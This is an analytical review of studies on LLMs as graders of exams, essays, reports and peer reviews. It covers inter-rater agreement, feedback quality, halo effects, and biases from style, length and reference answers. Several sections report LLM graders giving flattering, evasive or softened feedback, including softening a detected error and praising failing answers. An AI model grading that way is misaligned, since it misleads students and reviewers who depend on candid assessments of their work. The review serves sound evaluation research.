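In one legal study, qualified people gave the same answer nearly opposite scores. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a mock session of the Thai bar examination in which 42 law students and practitioners and eight LLMs answered three essay questions on partnership and company law. The examiners, who had written the questions and model answers, didn't know that any of the participants were LLMs. Out of 30 points, the LLMs averaged 13.1 and the humans 12.0.

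All three examiners, called A, B and C, then graded five participants' answers to all three questions, 15 answers in total. Twenty-six LLMs graded the same answers. Every grader had the question, the official grading regulation, the model answer and the participant's answer, and none saw another grader's score. Akarajaradwong and colleagues deliberately left out joint practice marking beforehand, because they wanted to measure the disagreement built into a benchmark that uses a single expert's marks as the truth. A trained and coordinated panel would probably have agreed more.

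Three of the LLMs, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, formed an "anchor" panel for closer study. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha within each panel:

| Answers | Three examiners | Three anchor LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (5 answers) | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Question 2 (5 answers) | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| Question 3 (5 answers) | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

On the ten answers to Questions 1 and 3 together, both panels had an alpha of 0.75. The gap comes from Question 2, where the examiners' negative alpha means that they disagreed more than chance would predict. Three of the five answers to that question were responsible:

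| Answer | A | B | C | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

One part of the question asked whether a seller could demand payment for a refrigerator from a company that had changed its directors. The seller could, because Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code protects people who deal with a company in good faith. In each of the three disputed answers, the candidate reached the correct conclusion but did not cite that section.

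Under the regulation, a correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 point if the reasoning behind it is "unusable", 5 to 6 if it is "acceptable" and 7 to 8 if it is "good". But the regulation has no rule for an answer that omits the decisive section. On the first answer, A considered the omission fatal and gave 1 point. B and C thought the candidate had made the good-faith argument without naming its source, and gave 7 and 8. A, B and C had all noticed the missing citation, as had the three anchor LLMs, so they disagreed only about how much it mattered.

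The wider group of LLMs did not divide in the same way. Akarajaradwong and colleagues classified each one by its average score on the three disputed answers:

- 22 averaged at least 5 and counted as siding with B and C;
- three averaged between 4.5 and 4.83, which is between the two camps;
- one, GPT-5.4 Nano, averaged 2.33, the closest to A's average of 1.33.

No LLM agreed with A on all three answers. Nano came close, scoring two of them 1 and 0.5, but it gave the third 5.5. Its correlation with A over all 15 answers was only 0.22, so its low scores may come more from erratic grading than from a strict view of the law. The 22 LLMs included large and small models from many companies, so switching to another supplier or a bigger model would not have added A's point of view.

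The classification overstates how closely the LLMs agreed with the majority. B and C gave the disputed answers between 6 and 8 points, and only 16 of the 22 LLMs averaged within that range. On the first answer, all three anchor LLMs called the reasoning "acceptable", a category that no examiner chose. The paper also overstates agreement on the undisputed answers by describing it as universal. Average scores on these 12 answers ranged from 4.7 for one LLM to 7.4 for another, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only two scores, 3.5 and 7.5, across all 15 answers.

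The anchor LLMs weren't especially lenient. Their signed bias against the average of the three examiners was between 0.2 and 0.4 points out of 10, whereas GPT-4o's in the Polish exam was almost 63 points out of 100. The difference may be because the anchor LLMs were newer or because most of the Thai answers had some merit, but the two studies aren't enough to separate these explanations.

### Why an alpha of 0.77 is not a sign of accuracy

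The LLMs agreed with one another more than the examiners did (an alpha of 0.77 against 0.36), but their agreement has several sources other than knowledge of Thai law. Alpha measures agreement, not correctness, so three graders who all misread a law in the same way would have an alpha of 1.

Most of the difference in agreement between the examiners and the LLMs comes from examiner A's view that omitting Section 1023/1 makes the reasoning unusable. Without A, the other two examiners have an alpha of 0.76, practically the same as the LLMs. Without the three disputed answers, alpha is 0.73 for all three examiners and 0.79 for the LLMs. If the Bar Council adopted A's view, A would have been right about all three answers, and the other two examiners and the LLMs would have been wrong despite agreeing more closely.

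The LLMs' agreement also depended heavily on the materials in the prompt. Their alpha fell to 0.57 without the grading regulation and to 0.47 without the model answer. The alpha of 0.77 is for three selected models. Among the 22 models that sided with B and C, it was 0.56.

These figures are imprecise because they are based on only 15 answers. The 95% confidence interval for alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners and from 0.54 to 0.91 for the anchor LLMs. The difference between the panels could be from 0.03 to 0.76.

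Agreement with other graders can be a misleading measure of quality. In the same paper, Akarajaradwong and colleagues ranked all 29 graders by their average correlation with the other 28. Claude 4.6 Opus came first, and the three certified examiners came 22nd, 24th and 27th. Because the other 26 graders were LLMs, a high rank mostly reflects similarity to other LLMs.

### Why a grader can be closer to the average than any expert

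Developers often choose a grader by its agreement with the average of several experts. Suppose that each expert's score is the profession's consensus plus an independent error with variance σ², and that the grader's score is the same consensus plus an error with variance τ². The expected squared differences are then

- 2σ² between two experts;
- τ² + σ² between the grader and one expert;
- τ² + σ²/n between the grader and the average of n experts.

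If a grader is exactly as noisy as an expert (τ² = σ²), its expected squared difference from the average of three experts is 1.33σ², a third less than the 2σ² expected between two experts. The grader appears to beat the experts only because it is compared with an average, which is less noisy than a single expert's score.

A fair test gives both the same target, by comparing one expert and the grader with the average of the remaining experts. The grader can still win this if it keeps to the middle. Calculated from the published Thai scores, the mean absolute errors are:

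| Target | Error of the third examiner | Error of Claude 4.6 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Average of B and C | 2.05 (A) | 0.85 |
| Average of A and C | 1.05 (B) | 0.98 |
| Average of A and B | 1.33 (C) | 1.17 |

Claude is closer every time, although it wrote three of the 15 answers, which may have affected its scores. It can be closer without sharing any examiner's opinion, because the average of conflicting scores can be one that every expert rejects. On the first disputed answer, the examiners gave 1, 7 and 8, which average 5.3, and Claude gave 5.5. But A thought the reasoning unusable, B and C thought it good, and nobody thought it merely acceptable.

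Borgohain and Mariathas give a similar reading of MedHELM, a set of medical tests for language models. The intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when raters' scores match exactly, was 0.47 between a jury of LLMs and clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the LLMs' small advantage to greater consistency rather than better judgment.

Averaging also affects which grader a developer picks. An LLM that graded the disputed answers as strictly as A did would be far from the average, and would score worse than one that graded them as B and C did. Averaging therefore excludes the minority view before anyone has decided whether it is wrong.

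### When more than one rating is defensible

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study tasks where a careful rater could justify more than one rating. The usual "forced choice" format makes the rater pick one. They propose asking instead for a "response set" of every rating the rater considers reasonable.

The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about a grader. For example, ten water specialists might judge whether a report on a well just under the nitrate limit gives enough warning. Four think only "yes" is defensible. The other six could defend either answer but choose "no" out of caution when they have to pick one. All ten would accept "yes" and only six would accept "no", but the majority label is "no", so a grader that answers "yes" is marked wrong and one that answers "no" is marked right.

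Guerdan and colleagues express this as

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the share of raters who hold each response set, E describes slips of attention, F describes how people choose one rating from their set, and O is the resulting distribution of forced choices. In the example, O is 40% "yes" and 60% "no". But O would be the same if six specialists had thought only "no" was defensible. Even with no slips, one can't work back from O to θ unless the form has an option for every response set, such as "both are defensible".

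An earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) gives an example in which five LLM graders rate online comments. Human raters could call a comment toxic or very toxic, or choose an option that combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". The researchers had to assume what share of the people who chose the combined option would also have accepted "toxic". With that share set at 30%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored best on the usual agreement measure, but it would have made the same decision as the human raters on 55% of comments, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. The published version covers 11 rating tasks and nine LLMs, and finds that standard validation can select a grader that performs up to 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets.

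They advise adding the missing options to the form where possible, or otherwise collecting response sets and comparing the share of humans who accept each rating with the grader's own. They also recommend collecting several ratings per item. In their simulations, going from one rating to three improved the choice of grader more than any change of agreement measure did. One rating per item matched that result when the form covered every response set.

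This research mostly concerns judgments such as toxicity, and no one has tried it on the Thai answers. Doing so would show whether A, who gave a 1, and B, who gave a 7, each accept the other's position as reasonable or think it is a mistake. If they accept each other's positions, a grader that gives either score should pass and one that gives 4 should not. If each thinks the other is mistaken, the examiners need to decide how many points to deduct for a missing citation and write that into the regulation. Until they do, no one can show that a grader applies the regulation correctly.

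Some disagreements between a grader and experts are still errors even when response sets are taken into account. Experts may differ over whether an answer deserves a 1 or a 7 but all reject a 10, in which case a grader that gives a 10 is wrong by any of their standards.

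## What LLM graders write in their feedback and what they leave out

A score doesn't tell a writer what to change, so the comments often matter more. An LLM grader's comments can be fluent and polite and still be of little use. Superficial feedback deals with form, coverage or tone and misses errors of substance. Evasive feedback avoids a verdict on quality, for example by offering praise or generic suggestions. The invented comments below all concern the same flaw in the report on the household well, which called the water safe although its nitrate was above the limit:

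| Kind of comment | Text |
|---|---|
| Expert | Nitrate is above the limit, so this water isn't safe to drink. The conclusion is wrong and the report can't go to the householder. |
| Superficial | The conclusion is short and clearly worded. Please add the name of the laboratory that tested the sample. |
| Evasive | Good use of the nitrate result. The conclusion could be even stronger with more discussion of the limit. |

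A writer who followed the superficial comment would name the laboratory but still send out the wrong conclusion. The evasive comment at least points to the right place, but the writer could satisfy it by adding a sentence about the limit, without learning that the conclusion was wrong.

The word "evasive" describes a comment's wording, not the model's motive. A model may write a mild comment because it missed the error or because it detected the error and described it softly, as GPT-4o did with the wrong legal provision in the Polish exam. The comment alone rarely shows which happened.

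### Comments on 3,041 student answers

Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, compared the comments that instructors and LLMs wrote on the same student answers. In ordinary assessments at a Spanish university, 79 students wrote 3,041 answers to 50 open questions on software engineering. An instructor gave each answer a comment and a whole-number grade from 0 to 10. Three inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, graded the same answers. Their prompt included the instructor's ideal answer but no graded examples.

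The LLMs' total scores were fairly close to the instructors' grades, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.82 and mean absolute errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points. DeepSeek was somewhat strict (a signed bias of −0.55), Qwen was lenient (+1.28) and Gemini was nearly neutral (+0.06). Judged by these figures alone, Gemini might seem a reasonable substitute for the instructor.

The comments differed much more. The table gives the share of comments that contained each element, with the range across the three LLMs:

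| Element | Instructors, all answers | LLMs, all answers | Instructors, answers graded 0 to 2 | LLMs, answers graded 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception | 15.0% | 4.8 to 7.4% | 31.5% | 5 to 7% |
| Praise | 63.7% | 78.1 to 87.1% | 22.6% | 47 to 57% |
| Suggestion | 15.8% | 74.6 to 92.0% | 3.3% | 60 to 77% |

The instructors pointed out misconceptions about twice as often in the weakest answers as in answers overall, while the LLMs' rate hardly changed. The LLMs often identified missing content, in 60% to 89% of their comments compared with 78% of the instructors'. But pointing out an omission doesn't correct a misconception. A student who thinks that a software container is a complete virtual machine won't learn otherwise from being told to mention two more features of containers. Zhao and colleagues describe the LLM feedback as a coverage checklist, which fits the definition of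 superficial feedback.

Part of the difference may be due to length. The LLM comments averaged 23 to 28 words and the instructors' averaged 59, so LLMs and instructors mentioned misconceptions at roughly similar rates per word across all answers. Length is a poorer explanation for the weakest answers, because most of the LLMs' comments on those included a suggestion, and about half included praise, even though they were short.

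The study also measured tone with VADER, a program that scores text from −1 to +1 using a list of positive and negative words. Instructors' comments averaged −0.07 on answers graded 0 to 2 and +0.45 on answers graded 8 to 10. The LLMs' comments averaged +0.17 to +0.26 on the weakest answers and +0.37 to +0.40 overall. Zhao and colleagues call the LLMs' tone uniformly positive. It was slightly less positive for poor answers, but its average stayed above zero at every grade level, so students with failing answers got little warning from it.

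Zhao and colleagues used a crude method to classify comments. Their program detected misconceptions by searching for fragments such as "confus" and "incorrect", so it would have missed a comment that explained an error in other words. They checked a sample by hand but give no error rate. If LLMs tend to describe errors less bluntly than instructors do, the true gap is smaller than the one in the table. The answers were also short, averaging about 540 characters, and the prompt didn't specifically ask for misconceptions. A stronger model or a more demanding prompt might have turned up more misconceptions, and the pattern might be different for long reports.

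### Sub-scores that rise and fall together

Besides a total and a comment, each LLM gave separate scores for coverage and accuracy, for justification and reasoning, and for terminology and clarity. These sub-scores correlated with each other at 0.82 to 0.99. Zhao and colleagues also calculated the variance inflation factor,

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in one sub-score that the other sub-scores predict. For Qwen's coverage score the factor was 44.6, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.98. Once a reader knows Qwen's other two scores, its coverage score adds almost nothing. Terminology was more independent, with factors of 3.4 to 7.1, but the other scores still predicted 71% to 86% of its variation.

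This looks like a halo effect, the tendency to give similar scores on all dimensions because of one overall impression. However, students who understand a topic also tend to reason about it well and use the right terms, so even a perfect grader's sub-scores would correlate. The instructors gave only one grade per answer, so there are no human sub-scores to compare with the LLMs'.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did have human sub-scores. This audit of 12 LLM graders first used a statistical model to remove what the quality of the essay, the severity of the grader and the difficulty of the criterion could explain. Any correlation that remained between sub-scores counted as halo. Two trained raters and 11 of the LLMs had scored the same traits on two sets of English school essays:

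| Essay set | Median halo of the LLMs | Halo of the two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

By this measure, the human raters had more halo than the typical LLM. But Sunkavalli's original comparison, which used different essays for the humans and the LLMs, had suggested the opposite, and Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. The correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 in the Spanish study therefore show that the LLMs' sub-scores carried little separate information, but not that LLMs are more prone to halo than people.

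In Sunkavalli's test of six cheaper models, scoring each dimension in a separate call reduced median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for LLMs, describes a related problem, "criteria entanglement", in which every dimension added to a rubric creates more ways for the scores to influence each other.

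### Feedback on a 1,500-word report

The closest match to professional reports is a set of 37 student drafts from a Hong Kong university, each about 1,500 words on local history and written after a visit to a relevant site. *Stretching AI's reach* (Lo, Wong and colleagues, 2025) analysed the feedback that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from early 2024, gave on these drafts. The model commented on each draft under nine rubric items covering content, organisation, language and referencing, which produced 333 comments. The prompt included instructions to evaluate the draft rigorously and to explain strengths and weaknesses with specific examples from the text.

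Two of the researchers, both experts in academic writing, checked every comment against its draft and judged 86.2% of them accurate. Of the 46 inaccurate comments, 29 were about referencing. Each of the 37 drafts received one comment on referencing, so 78% of those comments were wrong, compared with 6% of all the others. The typical error was a claim that citations had a consistent format when they didn't, or that the draft included a reference list when it had none.

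The model often failed to give examples as instructed. About 59% of the comments had none, and of the accurate comments that did include examples, 69.3% illustrated only strengths. Although 303 of the 333 comments contained some criticism, only 39 correctly illustrated a weakness with something from the draft. One student said in an interview that the feedback mentioned grammatical mistakes without specifying them.

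Some comments closely repeated the rubric. One stated that every body paragraph contained "well-integrated evidence", although two had none. The prompt may have encouraged this because it described only top-level work for each rubric item, so any comment that borrowed the rubric's wording would be praise. Lo and colleagues designed it this way because they had found that the system distinguished levels of performance better. The prompt also instructed the model to act as a helpful professor whose feedback encourages students, which partly explains the friendly tone.

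The model also missed errors that take some knowledge of the assignment to notice. A student writing about the Peak Tram, a hillside railway in Hong Kong, spent much of the draft on its capacity and construction materials instead of its historical significance, and visited the wrong museum. The student's teacher noticed both problems, but the LLM praised the detailed history and the evaluation of the museum. Lo and colleagues did not systematically analyse the teachers' comments, so the study can't show how often teachers made mistakes.

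### Accurate comments about small things

Feedback can be superficial even when every comment is correct. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,021 comments by 61 experienced American teachers with comments by six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on the same school essays. The comparison excluded inaccurate and irrelevant comments.

Of the remaining feedback, 73% of the models' comments were requests for mechanical fixes that required no new reasoning, compared with 48% of the teachers'. Requests for extra text were also more common from the models (28% against 18%). The models' comments less often called on students to connect ideas across the essay, interpret what their ideas implied or evaluate their own writing. Prompts designed to vary the models' comments mostly changed the vocabulary, and mechanical fixes remained more common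 than in the teachers' comments.

These figures combine all six models, two of which were small, so they don't show how GPT-5.2 did by itself. Nearly half of the teachers' comments asked for mechanical fixes too, so the models and teachers differ only in how often their feedback is superficial.

### Studies in which LLM comments compared well

Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, found that LLM comments identified more problems than human ones did. They used 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in English as a second language. Assessors with professional experience in English teaching had scored the reviews on nine criteria, with optional comments. Three LLMs did the same, either covering all nine criteria in one reply or responding to a separate prompt for each. The table shows the three main human assessors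 and GPT-4o:

| Assessor | Criteria with a comment | Problems per comment |
|---|---|---|
| Human B | 24% | 3.8 |
| Human C | 100% | 1.3 |
| Human F | 90% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o, one reply for all criteria | 100% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o, separate prompts | 100% | 6.1 |

With separate prompts, LLM comments were more likely to refer to a specific part of the review and offer a concrete correction. For criteria such as logical structure, they offered corrections more often than human comments did. When the LLMs covered everything in one reply, their comments were less specific than human ones. The Hong Kong system also covered its whole rubric in one prompt, which may be one reason its feedback was generic.

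The comments also contained more problems when the score was lower. For GPT-4o with separate prompts, the correlation between the score and the number of problems was −0.51, stronger than for any of the three human assessors. This is some evidence that LLM feedback differs between good and bad work, but the scores were GPT-4o's own, so the correlation shows only that its comments matched its scores. It doesn't show whether either matched the experts' view of the work.

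Counting problems also gives a missing comma the same weight as a broken argument. At 6.1 problems per criterion, GPT-4o would list about 55 for a review of average length (1,321 words), and the writer would still have to work out which ones mattered. An LLM extracted and classified the problems, and human annotators who checked samples mostly agreed with its work, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comments still need a large manual evaluation.

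In a proof-based computer science course, an LLM often found a real mistake but graded it more harshly than the teaching assistants did, or penalised students for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared how a graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and OpenAI's o3-mini graded 30 students' answers to a five-part question. The two humans chose the same rubric category for solution quality 87% of the time. The LLM agreed with the graduate assistants 67% of the time, and only 33% on the last part.

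Thirteen other teaching assistants then ranked the comments without knowing who had written them. They could also choose to write a new comment from scratch. In the 81 rankings that included comments from both human assistants, the results were:

| Option | Ranked first | Ranked last | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM comment | 28 | 23 | 2.46 |
| Graduate assistant's comment | 25 | 17 | 2.35 |
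| Undergraduate assistant's comment | 15 | 24 | 2.69 |
| New comment from scratch | 13 | 17 | 2.51 |

Participants ranked the LLM's feedback first most often, but they also ranked it last more often than the graduate assistants' feedback, which had the best average rank. They liked the LLM's detailed explanations of major errors. They found its feedback on correct proofs wordy, and when neither human had left a comment, they slightly preferred to write their own (60 rankings to 52). Mahinpei and colleagues studied only one question in one course, but their results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that LLM feedback avoids criticism.

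*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes two more blind comparisons in which LLM feedback did well. Students in a German teacher-education seminar found Llama 3 70B's comments about as helpful as their teachers'. Teaching assistants ranked GPT-3.5's explanations of programming errors almost as highly as those of the best human assistant. The assistants could check the explanations, but a student who doesn't know about an error can't tell that the feedback missed it. Perceived helpfulness is therefore weak evidence of substance, as it was when lay raters judged replies to people seeking advice.

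### Evidence that LLM feedback withholds criticism

To show that an LLM withholds criticism, a study has to rule out that the model missed the flaw. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), which comes closest, compared LLM feedback on the same essays with different descriptions of the student. When the description identified the student as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled, the feedback contained less constructive criticism and more praise. Since the essays were the same, missed flaws can't explain the difference. But the experiment doesn't show how much criticism LLMs withhold when they know nothing about the writer.

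*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) provides suggestive evidence from feedback on statistics exams, where some comments flattered students whose answers were wrong. One comment began with "Good work" and then reminded the student that a complete answer must address every part of the question.

LLM peer reviewers have also added too little criticism as papers got worse. *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared expert and LLM reviews of 1,683 machine-learning papers and counted the scientific concepts in each section. GPT-4o's sections on weaknesses contained 59% fewer concepts than the experts' did. Human reviews contained 50% more concepts for weak papers than for good ones, while GPT-4o's contained only 5.7% more. A short criticism with few technical terms can still be severe, so the concept count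 measures a review's detail better than its severity. GPT-4o's sections could also be thin because it failed to find the weaknesses.

Newer models don't all give generous scores. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had three models rate 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference:

| Reviewer | Median, rejected papers | Median, accepted papers |
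|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 |

Of the three models, only Gemini bunched its ratings towards the top, giving 16 of the 100 rejected papers an 8 out of 10. None of the models gave a 0 or a 10, though human reviewers gave both. The models' ratings also did not distinguish papers chosen for a talk from those chosen for a poster, though the human ratings did. That comparison favours the humans, because the conference used their ratings in making those decisions.

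Sunkavalli's results are further evidence against general leniency. On Brazilian exam essays, 11 of the 12 LLMs gave lower scores than the human reference, by up to 189 points out of 1,000. On two of four sets of English essays, the LLMs were relatively more lenient with weak essays than with strong ones. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Whether an LLM inflates scores for weak work therefore seems to depend on both the model and the task.

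LLM feedback doesn't always emphasize praise. Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, classified comments on single paragraphs from a university composition course by their main focus. The six LLMs almost never made praise the main focus. The course's teacher did so in 27% of comments on first drafts and 85% on final drafts, and more often for stronger students (42%) than for weaker ones (27%).

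These results are compatible with the Spanish study, which counted any praise within a comment, even if the rest of the comment was about something else. In both studies, human praise varied more with the quality of the work than LLM praise did, and a writer can learn little from praise that is nearly always present or nearly always absent.

### Prompts that demand a located error and a verdict

Prompts that required specific feedback still produced flawed feedback in several studies. Each study tested part of an obvious remedy for vagueness, which is to make the grader quote the faulty passage, explain the error and state whether the work is acceptable. The Hong Kong prompt required examples from the text, but most comments had none. The essay study by Tan and colleagues required every comment to quote an exact excerpt, but the comments were still mostly about mechanical fixes. In the Polish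 exam, GPT-4o had to list the deficiencies behind each score but still missed disqualifying ones.

Telling the model what kinds of feedback exist didn't help much. Almousa and colleagues added definitions of their feedback categories to the prompt, with and without examples. For five of the six models, both versions moved the mix of feedback further from the teachers'. Asking about one criterion at a time worked best, making comments on literature reviews more specific, but that study didn't test whether the comments identified the most serious flaws.

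None of these studies graded the same reports with both an ordinary prompt and one that required the grader to locate an error and give a verdict, so there is little evidence for this remedy. A fair test would also need to include sound reports, because a grader that must always name an error may exaggerate a trivial one. The teaching assistants saw a mild form of this when the LLM asked for more explanation in proofs that were already correct.

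## Experiments on what sways an LLM grader

A grader that gives well-written reports high scores may be responding to the writing or to the sound work that often comes with it. Comparing its scores for different reports can't show which, so an experiment needs to change one feature of a report and keep everything else the same. For example, an experimenter could put the household-well report into slang but keep its measurements and its wrong conclusion. Any change in the score beyond the grader's usual variation would come from the style.

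### Style

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, ran an experiment of this kind. They wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three altered versions of each answer without changing its content. Two open models from 2024, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored every version from 1 to 10. The prompt told them not to penalise grammar, spelling, style or informal language, but the altered essays still lost points:

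| Change to the essay | Points lost, LLaMA | Points lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

In mathematics and programming, the same changes lowered scores very little, and only one of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant drop (0.40 points). The solution to an equation is right or wrong however the student words it, but an essay's score depends on an overall judgment that style can influence. Professional reports are closer to essays in this respect.

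Jadhav and colleagues gave each question one human score and didn't have people grade the altered versions. Teachers with the same instructions might also have deducted points. Slang can make an argument less precise, so some of the deductions may be fair. The experiment included no 2026 models.

Style can therefore make a grader too harsh as well as too lenient. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024), ChatGPT gave 1,783 essays an average of 1.90 on a scale from 1 to 6, while two human raters averaged 4.26 and 4.27. Llama was closer, at 3.62. These averages don't show why the models were harsher. *LLMs Show Weak Agreement with Human Essay Graders* (gentic.news, 2026), an AI-written summary of a March 2026 study, reports that GPT and Llama models gave higher scores than people did to short, underdeveloped essays, but lower scores to longer essays with minor errors. The study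 compared existing essays, so it can't show that the minor errors caused the low scores, though the experiment by Jadhav and colleagues makes this more likely.

### Length

LLM graders ranked longer answers higher in a recent medical study. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising American physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote each one. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for the question, the grader, the model that wrote the answer and the order of presentation. In 200 simulated patient consultations, the advantage was between 1.66 and 3.00 places.

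This is a correlation, and longer answers may have contained more useful information, since completeness was one of the five grading criteria. Ansari and colleagues also describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) that avoids this problem. It paired long medical responses with unrelated questions, and the responses still received high scores. Being thorough doesn't make a response to the wrong question useful, so length can outweigh content for some graders. The essay study found the opposite pattern, with short essays scoring too high, so no single correction for length would work across tasks.

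### Knowledge that the grader lacks

A grader can't detect some errors from the report alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked an AI assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to determine the cost, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. An LLM grader that was given only the answer found no error in three runs. When it was also given the passages, it flagged the answer and quoted the range.

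Kumar and colleagues tested LLM graders on 1,100 claims, with and without the document that each claim should agree with. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong claims caught and the share of correct claims passed, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. A more capable model didn't make up for the missing document, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini.

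Missing information often made the grader harsh. Without the original article, Gemini flagged 93% of the incorrect sentences in a set of news summaries, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct ones.

Unfounded criticism can also make the work worse. In another experiment, two small models revised their own answers using Gemini's comments. When Gemini saw the answers but not the instructions for them, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the models to revise without giving them comments raised the share to 87%.

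An LLM may not need to do a task well to grade it well. In *SciEx* (2024), a study of science exams, the stronger models' grades for whole exams correlated highly with the experts' grades, even though the models were far from perfect at solving the exams. For single questions, the highest correlation was about 0.7. Giving the models reference answers and graded examples generally improved the correlation on single questions.

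### When a reference answer helps and when it misleads

A reference answer supplies some of the missing knowledge, but its effect depends on how many good answers there are. Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash different materials in two tasks. The first had questions with one correct answer, and the second had news summaries, where many versions can be acceptable. The table shows balanced accuracy:

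| Material | One correct answer | Many acceptable summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Source | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Reference answer or summary | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Source and reference | about 0.90 | 0.618 |

The first column partly reflects an easy comparison, because a correct answer repeats the reference. In the second task, giving Gemini a correct reference summary along with the article raised the share of correct sentences it flagged from 31% to 70%. Two good summaries can select different facts, and a true sentence with no counterpart in the reference then looks unsupported even though the article supports it.

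Kumar and colleagues wrote down numerical predictions before their experiments. Many were wrong, but the two about reference summaries held, and repeat runs gave nearly the same figures. They tested only one grader on one set of summaries. Still, reports resemble summaries more than they resemble short factual answers. A model report on the well might recommend a particular treatment system, and a grader could wrongly mark down another report for recommending a different system that works equally well.

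*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, used an LLM grader that was too strict. The grader agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. On 10.8% it rejected an answer the humans had accepted, and on only 0.9% it accepted one they had rejected. It therefore passed 85% of the answers the humans accepted and caught 97% of those they rejected, almost the reverse of the pattern in the Polish exam. Some of the answers it wrongly failed were factually correct but less specific than it required. The raters were two of the study's authors, who had the official answers but weren't necessarily legal experts, so a lawyer might have sided with the grader on some of the disputed answers.

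A model's own beliefs can also compete with the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with false ones that conflicted with what the grader believed. The prompt still told the grader to judge answers against the reference. For each question, the grader saw one answer that matched the new reference and one that matched the old. The table shows the share of correct verdicts on a set of science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same type:

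| Grader | Original reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the answers matched the false reference, so a grader that rejected everything would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy was close to that. The most common error was to reject an answer that matched the reference in the prompt. Replacing the original reference with an answer that the grader believed hardly changed accuracy, which is good evidence that the conflict with its beliefs caused the errors. Detailed instructions, examples and prompts to reason step by step didn't solve the problem.

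Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists in more capable models. That fits their comparisons of model size, but not their results for GPT-5, whose accuracy fell by no more than 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. Reasoning also helped Qwen3 considerably. If an expert's reference relies on a recently changed rule, an older grader that doesn't know about the change may fail a correct report for following the new rule. This risk seems much smaller with newer reasoning models.

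### Credit for the right words

Another proposed cause is keyword matching, in which a grader credits expected terms and true statements even if they don't answer the question. "High nitrate can harm infants, and the limit is 50 milligrams per litre" is true, but it doesn't tell the householder whether this well is safe. Keyword matching is a poor explanation for why the long medical responses scored well when paired with unrelated questions, since a response to a different question would contain few of the expected terms.

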